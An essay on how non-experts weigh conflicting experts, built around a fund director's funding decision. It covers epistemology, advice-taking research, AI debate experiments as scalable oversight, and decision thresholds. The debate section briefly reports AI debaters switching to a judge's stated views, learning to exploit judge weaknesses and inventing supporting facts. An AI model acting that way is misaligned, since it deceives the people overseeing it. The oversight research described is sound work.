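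A novice who counts experts can't easily tell whether they reached their views independently. People who reject a scientific consensus often say that it is the product of groupthink. To assess this, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Scientists ought to do so a great deal, since co-authors often couldn't repeat each other's part of the work, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Only someone who knows the field well can say when this reliance has become excessive.

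Interests and track records are also weak guides to whom to believe. Each side accuses the other of having a financial motive, and even honest scientists need grants. A track record can show skill without showing good judgement. A driver whose new brake pads work well knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The director would have the same difficulty judging an evaluator who had turned down many programmes, because nobody knows how those programmes would have done.

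Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement outside their own field, as when a virologist decides whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Levy argues that a novice who decides which of two experts is right is doing much the same thing with less training. In his view, people mostly use the criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts universities will trust the people universities employ. If someone starts out trusting the wrong institutions, checking credentials just as carefully will lead them further wrong.

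### Replies, and what survives between partisans

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had been more hopeful. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo 2023), she argued in 2011 that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills could work out whom to believe about climate change, partly because they could discover that those who deny human responsibility for it avoid peer review. Levy could answer that this helps only people who already trust peer review.

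Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also compare Goldman's list with evidence Hugo Mercier collected on how people assess what others tell them. People already pay attention to a speaker's past performance, access to the facts and incentives, and to what the majority thinks, so ordinary listeners have some of the skill Goldman wanted. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo criticise him for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased, when large groups regularly choose bad experts. They add that nobody has yet produced a systematic account of how novices actually choose.

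Levy himself gives a better reply in a footnote, where he concedes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, because a novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. The fund's two evaluators may well agree that the comparison group is suitable only if its families had incomes similar to the participants' before the programme began. If they do, the director can look up the incomes, and she needs to know much less statistics to apply the test.

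The director's situation is also easier than the ones that worry Levy most, which are long public disputes, some of which dishonest people have worked hard to confuse. He points out that if the track records in such a dispute were easy to read, they would have settled it already. The fund's dispute is a few weeks old, and perhaps nobody has checked the track records yet. The director can also demand records, set the questions and hire a third expert, none of which a member of the public can do.

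Both her experts are partisans, a problem Goldman mentions only briefly, and this makes some of his five sources nearly useless. Forensic experts scored offenders differently depending on who had hired them, so being hired by one side can be enough to bias an expert. Because both evaluators have a side, their interests roughly cancel, and she learns something only if one of them has a further interest, such as a contract to evaluate the full programme. Both teams' experts will have adequate credentials, so comparing those tells her little. Each team will also pick its supporters as it picked its sites, so agreement is informative only from people neither team chose.

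The exchange of arguments can still help a decision-maker judge whom to believe, but in a more limited way. Levy is surely right that smoothness is a poor guide. But if both teams had a week, the same records and a statistician, and one still hasn't answered a serious objection in writing, it probably has no good answer. Slow wits or poor coaching are unlikely to be the reason. When both sides have had time to prepare, the decision-maker should therefore give less weight to polish and more to unanswered objections.

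When the director cannot check the arguments, track records are the most reliable evidence, as long as she compiles them herself and includes every forecast she can find. She should also listen for concessions. If the critics' evaluator admits that the income figures match, she can probably believe him, because he would have preferred to say that they don't.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing advice

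Suppose the director finds a statistician outside both teams whom she has good reason to trust. She then has to decide what to do with her own opinion when it differs from the statistician's.

One answer comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of authority Linda Zagzebski later applied to belief. Lackey explains and criticises both in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. On Zagzebski's view, an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is late, but she doesn't weigh that against the law. A person may treat someone as such an authority if she honestly judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing him than by working things out herself.

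Raz argues mainly from track records. Suppose the statistician is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the director on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and he will be right on about 73% of those. If she always follows him, she will be right 80% of the time. If she overrules him in a quarter of their disagreements, and picks those cases no better than at random, she will be right only 75% of the time.

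Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on guessing. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on 75% of their guesses, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey replies that following an authority except when one knows he is wrong is a better policy than always following him. If the director can see, in five cases out of every hundred, that the statistician has misread a table, and corrects him, she will be right 85% of the time. To do this she has to keep considering her own reasons. Raz's arithmetic therefore supports a narrower rule, that she should overrule the statistician only in the kinds of case where she is right more often than he is. Those do not include cases where she has only a vague feeling that he is too pessimistic.

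Lackey also asks how anyone could notice that an authority had said something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his own belief about the pills more. But Lackey points out that he first has to compare the advice with what he already knows, which is weighing it. And if two authorities contradict each other, the patient can't let both replace his reasons, and he can't choose between them without weighing something.

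This last difficulty seems decisive for the fund's director, whose two evaluators tell her opposite things. Lackey proposes instead that we treat every expert as an adviser, whose testimony we weigh with the rest of the evidence. Her example is jurors who hear experts from the prosecution and the defence. There would be little need for a jury if either expert's word were final, and nobody tells the jurors that it is.

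One objection is that a novice may have nothing to weigh. John Hardwig, whose work Goldman was answering, argued that laypeople have to rely on experts blindly. For example, a person who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue might have no idea how to evaluate the answer. Lackey responds that the person can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and can give the scientist's word so much weight that it nearly always prevails over other evidence. That seems right, but the novice still needs Goldman's list to judge the scientist's reliability.

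Lackey is less convincing when she says that a novice who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. These qualities are good reasons to choose a hospital's ethics consultant, who mainly helps people think through a choice. But they are weak evidence of which expert is right about a comparison group, and a coached partisan can display all three.

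### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have measured what people do with advice. In a typical experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance she moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the director starts at 40, hears 80 and ends at 52, the estimate has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.30. The weight is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it.

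*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites two summaries of research on how much weight people give advice. A 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, while a recent meta-analysis of 129 samples, with more than 17,000 people, found an average of 0.39. The newer figure may be slightly too high because of selective publication. In both summaries, people usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) builds on the theory that people do this because they know more of the reasons for their own judgement than for anyone else's.

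Whether 0.39 is too low depends on who is better informed. If the two estimates have independent errors that don't lean in either direction, the best weight to put on the advice is

$$\frac{s_{\text{own}}^2}{s_{\text{own}}^2 + s_{\text{adviser}}^2}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of each person's error. Two equally good estimates deserve equal weight, 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of the director's, she should give him 0.8. A weight of 0.39 would be right only if his errors were 25% larger than hers, which can't be true of most advisers.

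People in the experiments responded only a little to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They gave an average weight of 0.48 to advisers who sounded good, 0.37 to those with a neutral description and 0.32 to those who sounded poor. The last two figures were too close to treat as different. So the director will probably give too little weight to an excellent statistician and too much to a bad one.

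People also differ more than the averages suggest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several experiments and found that the weights clustered at three points, which corresponded to refusing the advice, adopting it and compromising. If three people in ten ignore the advice, one adopts it and six move a little less than halfway, the average weight is still 0.39. People seem to decide first whether to compromise, and only then how far to move.

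Most of these participants dealt with an anonymous adviser through a computer, and the advisers weren't usually arguing for a side. A partisan's estimate probably does lean toward their side, and the formula no longer applies. Discounting the advocates' 80% is therefore more reasonable than discounting the same figure from the analyst.

Much less research deals with conflicting advisers. In experiments where people combined three to nine opinions, including their own, they gave weight to those near their own and ignored the distant ones. In an experiment that Himmelstein reanalysed, people estimating the distances between European capitals discounted advice that was either very different from their first estimate or very similar to it.

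Ignoring outliers is often sensible, but only when they are far from the group's consensus. Suppose the director's estimate is 40% and four advisers say 38%, 70%, 72% and 75%. If she keeps only the opinions near her own, she ends at 39%. If she instead drops the two estimates furthest from the median of 70%, which are 38% and her own 40%, she ends at about 72%. Before doing that, she should ask, as Goldman does, whether the estimates are independent. If the three high ones all come from the programme manager's spreadsheet, they count as one opinion, and averaging it with the 38% and her own 40% gives about 50%.

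Because of this habit, the director's first guess may decide which side she listens to in a hearing. Her guess of 40% is closer to the critics' 25% than to the advocates' 80%, and she may find the critics more sensible for that reason alone. Her guess is based on the record of similar programmes, so a figure far from it needs more support, but she should ask for that support before dismissing the figure.

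### What to check and what to take on trust

The director rarely has to trust an expert about a whole question. An objection such as "the comparison group is unsuitable" combines several claims, and she can check some of them in an afternoon. Each step of the following procedure is based on the arguments or experiments above, but nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole.

1. She asks both evaluators to break the disputed question into smaller claims, and to mark the ones they agree on. They should also say what would settle each of the others.
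2. She sorts the disputed claims into those she can check now, those that events will settle soon and those she can't check at all.
3. She sets aside any claim that wouldn't change her decision either way.
4. For each claim that remains, she finds an expert whom neither team chose, and looks up how his earlier judgements turned out.
5. She gives him the data and the question before he sees either memo, and writes down how sure she is once he has answered.

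For the comparison group, the result might look like this.

| Claim | What the director does |
|---|---|
| The two groups of families had similar incomes at the start | Looks up the incomes |
| The researchers lost touch with a third of the comparison families | Counts them in the records |
| Families at the site will start falling behind on rent this winter | Waits for the winter figures, if the decision can wait |
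| The missing families would have changed the result | Asks an outside statistician |

She can then work out how much trust the decision requires. Suppose that the first two checks go well, the decision can't wait for winter, and only the missing families are left. If they wouldn't have changed the result, she puts the programme's chance of working at 60%. If they would have, she puts it at 30%. With a burden of proof of 50%, she needs a probability $p$ that the result stands such that

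$$0.6p + 0.3(1-p) \geq 0.5$$

which means that $p$ must be at least two thirds. If she starts at 50% and the statistician is as reliable as the first one in the earlier example, his saying that the result stands takes her to 80%. The programme's chance of working is then 54%, and she can fund it. If he says the opposite, it is 36%, and she should refuse. Had the higher figure been 45% instead of 60%, no answer from him could have brought her up to 50%, and she could have saved his fee.

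Confidence in a conclusion should fall quickly as the number of claims taken on trust grows. If the advocates' conclusion depends on four separate claims, and the director is 90% sure of each, she should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. Checking even one of them herself is worthwhile.

The director also has to make sure that the expert has done the work. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who comes back from a day off and correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The specialist hasn't seen the scans and knows the diagnosis only because a colleague mentioned it, so she couldn't answer any questions about it. A judge who repeats a critic's claim without verifying it is in the same position, which is also a concern in experiments with AI debaters. So the director should ask the statistician which missing families worried him most, and why. He won't be able to tell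 her if he has only skimmed somebody else's report.

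## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

The fund's director may never find out whether her statistician was right about the missing families. Most experiments on opposed sides have the same problem. Thibaut and Walker's tavern-brawl trial, for example, had no known right answer. Researchers who study debates between AI systems avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know. Their debaters also usually know more than the judge, as the director's two evaluators know more than she does. The experiments can therefore measure how often a judge reaches the right answer by listening to better-informed debaters who contradict each other.

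### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their human supervisors. In their version, the two debaters are equally capable, the judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdicts can serve as rewards in training. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

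Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which comes in two versions. In assigned consultancy, they give the consultant an answer to defend. That answer is wrong about half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right about half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant works out its own answer and defends it. If it is right on 74% of questions, a judge who always trusts it is too. Debate can therefore lead to more accurate judgments than assigned consultancy without improving on open consultancy.

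### Debates about a hidden text

Results up to 2024 were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help human judges answer hard reading questions when they lacked full access to the text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text but hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

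Khan's last result is surprising because the persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested did well by making more claims, accurate or not. But those persuaders had no opponent, while debaters in the hidden-text experiments had one and could cite verified quotations. Persuading the judge there depends partly on finding the best quotations, and the text presumably contains better ones for the right answer.

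According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that some of the benefit came from fetching evidence the judge lacked. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on questions the judge could see in full, including mathematics and coding, and found that it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

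The fund's director faces both kinds of question. She hasn't visited the pilot sites, so she can learn facts from a debate about them. She has read both memos on the comparison group twice, so on that question she needs help judging what she has already read.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the second kind of question. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, which was the same but had no critic. It used 976 programming problems, whose solutions could be checked with hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, whose solutions had to match a grid exactly.

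Plain accuracy would have flattered a judge that approves everything. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 74% of the time and useless. So the researchers scored the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" separately, and averaged the two scores. The score for one verdict is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{rightly given}}{2 \times \text{rightly given} + \text{wrongly given} + \text{wrongly withheld}}$$

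The judge that approves everything scores 148/174 (about 0.85) for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of 0.43. In the table below, a gain of one point is 0.01 on this scale. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which a review of sample transcripts found that the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Solved alone by debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
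|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. The two puzzle results come from only 120 problems, so the true gains could range from about 6 to 25 points. In the last two pairings, a small benefit of three to five points remains possible.

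Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved. That share fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic could point to an input that made a program fail, or to a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had initially rejected too many correct solutions. After it saw only the critic's opening verdict, its approval rate rose by 33 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones. A critic who had to object every time couldn't have helped it approve more correct solutions.

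Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. Suppose the judge and the critic are each right 70% of the time, independently, and the judge can't check the critic's reasons. They are both right 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If the judge picks a side at random whenever they disagree, it is right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as without the critic.

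The second condition is that the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked much less after a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised what the critic said.

Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings can't show whether each one is necessary. The checking may also have contributed little. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge that just obeyed the critic would have done about as well. But these critics gave their own opinion. A director who obeyed a critic paid only when the deal fails would reject every deal, so checking probably matters more to the director than it did to these judges.

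The evidence for the first condition is better, because the researchers also changed the judge while keeping everything else the same. With the same speeches from Qwen3.5-122B, replacing the smaller judge with a model as large as the debaters raised the consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.81, while the debate score stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3, so the critic had mostly been making up for the judge's weakness.

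Elasky and colleagues also removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. The smaller judge then improved by 8 points in consultancy but barely changed in debate, which cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. The researchers treat this as the safer estimate for that pairing. When the judge turned against a solution that both debaters supported, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Although telling a weak judge to be suspicious made it worse, it did better when given a particular objection to check.

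Nearly all the benefit came from one independent check. Rebuttals didn't help. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't help either, and it lowered the score in one of the two pairings where the researchers tried it.

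The director should still read the advocates' replies. Elasky and colleagues tested only objections of the kind that no reply can overcome, such as a program failing on a particular input. If the critics say that the pilot staff were unusually keen, the advocates may be able to answer them, for example with a staff survey from ordinary sites.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five experiments, using ten scientific topics that few people know well. For each question they wrote a true and a false statement. For example, one pair stated that in the 1970s the American government banned supersonic passenger flights (true) or that it paid for research into them and then gave up on the idea (false). Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.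 In the consultancy version, participants questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned.

The main comparison involved 172 of the 507 people. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
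| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

People who read a debate gave up 11% of their right answers (4 of 38) and corrected 35% of their wrong ones (19 of 54). People who talked to a consultant gave up 44% of their right answers and corrected 41% of their wrong ones. They seem to have shifted toward whichever answer the consultant argued for, and they came away much more confident.

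Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 for the improvement after debate. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the debate had no effect. The observed split of 19 changes to 4 would give a p-value of about 0.003 if this were the only test, but the researchers rightly corrected for the number of tests they ran. The result is still fragile, because a split of 18 to 5 would have raised the corrected value to roughly 0.1, above the usual limit of 0.05.

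Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105, but neither rise was significant after correction. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people. Ten percentage points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the first group's sixteen, because that group started unusually low.

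The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate improves accuracy. The researchers compared each group with its own starting accuracy. The two groups' final accuracies differed by 9 percentage points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 25% of the time. Their changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. The consultant also had to defend an assigned answer, so people in the consultancy group weren't hearing an adviser's honest opinion.

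Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people who started with a false belief about the topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That is still worse than tossing a coin. An earlier study, by Salman Rahman and colleagues in 2025, tested beliefs that people hold more strongly, about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that debate also did better than consultancy in that study. People improved less than in Carro's study, but they had started with higher accuracy, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that strong beliefs are harder to correct.

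After a debate, confident answers were more likely to be right. Among people who judged debates alone or before talking to others, 61% of all final answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A director who feels sure after hearing both sides therefore has some reason to trust that feeling. She has much less reason to trust it after hearing only one adviser, since people in the consultancy group gained the most confidence but no accuracy.

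After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The researchers think this suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the plausible range for the 58.4% figure is 49% to 67%, so the benefit may not carry over at all.

People were most accurate when their votes were combined. The researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their votes afterwards. The accuracy of simple majorities rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, close to the 63% that the majority calculation gives for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements had a corrected p-value of 0.028, but they reuse answers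 from the same people, so they don't separately confirm that debate works. Weighted voting also got only two more groups right than simple voting did. Letting people discuss the debate with each other left accuracy at about 62%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI models as judges

The same debates helped AI judges much less consistently. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models already picked the true statement about 80% of the time, so a debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044), but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.068). These p-values fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 limit, but the two results are about equally strong as evidence, and neither is very strong. The clearest result was a drop from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller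 model.

Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a general belief, either true or false, to imitate people with prior opinions. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards its assigned belief, although the shifts were small enough to be chance. A model told to believe something may just be following instructions, so it is a doubtful stand-in for a stubborn person.

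Panels made up of copies of one AI model did badly when the judges had to agree. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after they reached a consensus. When identical judges could discuss without having to agree, those in the minority gave in more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

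Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found something similar when AI models compared pairs of answers. Combining the verdicts of three different models reduced contradictory verdicts by 2% to 13% compared with the best of the three. When copies of one model debated the verdict, contradictions usually increased, and in one case more than doubled. The study mainly measured consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Its debaters were also the judges, whereas the fund's teams argue in front of a separate judge. Still, the result gives a director who consults several colleagues another reason to collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

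### Speaking order and the debater's own beliefs

AI judges are also sensitive to the order in which they see answers. Feng and colleagues showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The most consistent model gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the pairs, and the least consistent on 76%. When different people saw the same hard pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time, though some of that was ordinary disagreement between people.

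For this reason, many debate experiments have both debaters write each round at the same time and show the judge the arguments in both orders. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared this format with debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying. The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. It had an extra chance to attack, and its opponent couldn't answer its last argument. The fund's director can easily remove this advantage by setting one deadline for both teams' briefs and another for both teams' replies.

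The same study tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe. The researchers asked four models moral and political questions several times, kept 145 questions with stable answers, and had the models defend both sides before an AI judge. Debaters won more often when they defended their own stated view. But when another model compared single arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it rated the ones against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

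The judge's own opinions could explain the first finding more simply than the difficulty of lying, so the finding is not clear support for the idea that lying is hard or for Nemeth's preference for sincere critics. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If it shared the debaters' opinions, which seems likely for models with similar training, they would win more often when they defended those opinions because the judge already agreed. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the sincere side was right more often.

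When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the models, the models often switched to the judge's side. The fund's staff do much the same after hearing that the director finds the programme promising. Debaters trained to win can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

### What carries over to human teams

The director can test the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions on her own critic. She picks twenty old proposals whose outcomes she can look up but neither of them remembers, and each of them separately predicts which ones succeeded. This is Goldman's track-record test with her own score added for comparison. If the critic gets 16 right and she gets 11, she has good reason to listen to him. If they both get 12, his opinion alone is worth little to her, and she should listen only for facts she can check. With only twenty cases, a lead of one or two is too small to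 mean anything.

For the second condition, she can write down what she did about each objection. If she writes only that the analyst expects staff costs to double, she is behaving like the judges who summarised, whereas adding up the overtime for March and finding it 40% over budget would count as checking.

The critic should also be free to agree. An assigned opponent who must object to everything can't reassure a director who is too inclined to refuse, the way the AI critic reassured Opus 4.5. The Vatican's prosecutor who examined Charles Borromeo was free to agree, and did. The director can also shorten the hearing by listening once to each objection she can test, looking it up, and using the time saved for replies to the objections she can't test.

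Other features of the experiments apply less well to the fund. The two debaters were usually copies of the same model, so they had similar skill. The fund's teams may not, and a debate between a brilliant advocate and a nervous analyst could easily do worse than the ones Carro and colleagues staged. The AI debaters also had no careers to protect, no senior judge to fear, and no programme to run afterwards.

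In some ways the director is better off than the people in these experiments, who read a few hundred words about an unfamiliar subject, had little at stake, and had agreed not to look anything up. She has weeks, the analyst's table and the power to demand records. An AI debater defending a false statement could also invent supporting facts without consequences, while a member of the fund's staff who invented a site result would probably lose his job.

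The biggest gap between these experiments and the director's decision is that the experiments used questions with checkable answers, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. Whether the fund should spend $2 million on this programme depends partly on results that don't exist yet, and partly on what else the money could do. Elasky and colleagues think that critics might also help with harder-to-check work, such as a research proposal that hides a doubtful assumption, but they haven't tested this. Until somebody does, these experiments are better evidence for how the director should handle the checkable parts of the dispute, such as the families' incomes and the wage bill, than for how she should make the final choice.

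## Making, recording and checking the decision

Once the hearing is over and the fund's director has checked what she can, she can estimate the probability that the programme works. To decide yes or no, she also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Where to set the burden of proof

If the director funds a programme that fails, the fund loses $2 million. If she refuses one that would have succeeded, it forgoes $1 million, which is what the benefits would have been worth after subtracting the cost. When the programme works with probability $p$, funding it has an expected loss of $(1-p) \times \$2$ million, and refusing it has an expected loss of $p \times \$1$ million. Funding is the cheaper risk when $p$ is more than two thirds. In general, she should act if

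$$p > \frac{\text{loss from wrongly acting}}{\text{loss from wrongly acting} + \text{loss from wrongly refusing}}$$

which here is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. After a hearing with three good sites and three bad ones her estimate was 0.33, so she should refuse. If the analyst's table shows that seven of the ten sites succeeded, her estimate is 0.81 and she should fund the programme.

Both losses are guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough. At 0.81 she should fund the programme as long as refusing one that would have succeeded means forgoing more than about $470,000. At 0.33 she should refuse unless the forgone benefit would be more than about $4 million. At 0.60 she needs to estimate the losses more carefully, because raising the forgone benefit from $1 million to $1.4 million would reverse the decision.

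The law professor John Kaplan proposed the same rule for trials in 1968. *The Uncertainty of Proof* goes through the derivation and finds that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1 + D_g/D_i}$$

where $D_g$ is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and $D_i$ the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad, the jury has to be 91% sure. MIT OpenCourseWare (2012) gives the rule for civil cases too, where 50% is enough if a mistake in either direction is equally bad. Some legal scholars would even use it to decide when a court may punish people to prevent future crimes, according to Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*. Trading off harms like this is uncomfortable when somebody may go to prison. Nobody has a right to the fund's $2 million, so the director can use the rule with fewer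 qualms.

At the fund, the advocates bear the burden of proof, since the director will refuse unless they convince her that the chance of success is at least 0.67. She could instead require the critics to convince her that the chance of failure is above 0.33, and her decision would be the same as long as she has an estimate. Who bears the burden matters when evidence on a particular claim is missing. In Shin's model, she does best to count the missing evidence against whichever team was more likely to know. So if the critics run the finance office, they should have to show that staff costs will double, even though the advocates are asking for the money.

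The director should write down the losses and the burden of proof before the hearing. Otherwise, if she has come to like the programme and her estimate is 0.60, she may sincerely decide that refusing a success would forgo $1.4 million after all, which lowers the burden to 0.59. If the hearing shows that one of the losses was wrong, she can change it, but she should keep the old figure and record why she changed it. Knowing the burden early also helps the teams decide whether another month of work could make a difference.

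### Paying for more evidence

The director can also put off the decision and gather more evidence, as a court can. Linköping University's *Meeting 13*, a set of lecture slides, describes a court that convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 98%. Even above that threshold, the court may think more evidence could change the verdict.

Suppose the fund has no table, and the director has heard only about the three good sites and the three bad ones. At 0.33 she would refuse. She could instead pay someone to find out what happened at the other four sites. She would fund the programme only if all four had succeeded, which has an 18% chance. Her estimate would then be 0.807 before rounding, and funding the programme would gain on average

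$$0.807 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.193 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 \approx \$421{,}000$$

The four results are therefore worth 18% of $421,000, or about $76,000. If each site visit costs $5,000 and the families can wait a month, she should pay for the visits.

Paying for only one of the four results, chosen at random, would waste money, because even a success would raise her estimate only to 0.52 and she would still refuse. Two successes would raise it to 0.66, just short of what she needs. But she doesn't have to pay for all four visits in advance. She can have the sites visited one at a time and stop at the first failure, since a single failure rules out seven successes.

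### The decision to raid Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to act or wait after the CIA followed a courier to a large compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The agency thought that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living there. Analysts saw a man pacing at the compound nearly every day but couldn't identify him, according to *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014).

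Obama's advisers disagreed widely about the odds that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Most people said about 80%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes these figures from a book by the journalist Mark Bowden, who gave the lowest figure as 20% in a radio interview with BTPM (2012).

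In late April a separate team of analysts reviewed the evidence. Hickok says they had 48 hours and came up with three other explanations: bin Laden used the compound but wasn't there at the time, a different al-Qaeda leader lived there, or the courier had left al-Qaeda and now worked for an unknown criminal. They thought the first was the most convincing of the three. Their estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 40% to 60%.

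At the last big meeting, on 28 April, Obama said the odds were fifty-fifty. He asked everyone in the room for advice, including junior officials, and gave his decision the next morning. American forces found bin Laden at the compound and killed him. Three days after the raid, Obama called it "a 55/45 situation", according to The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011).

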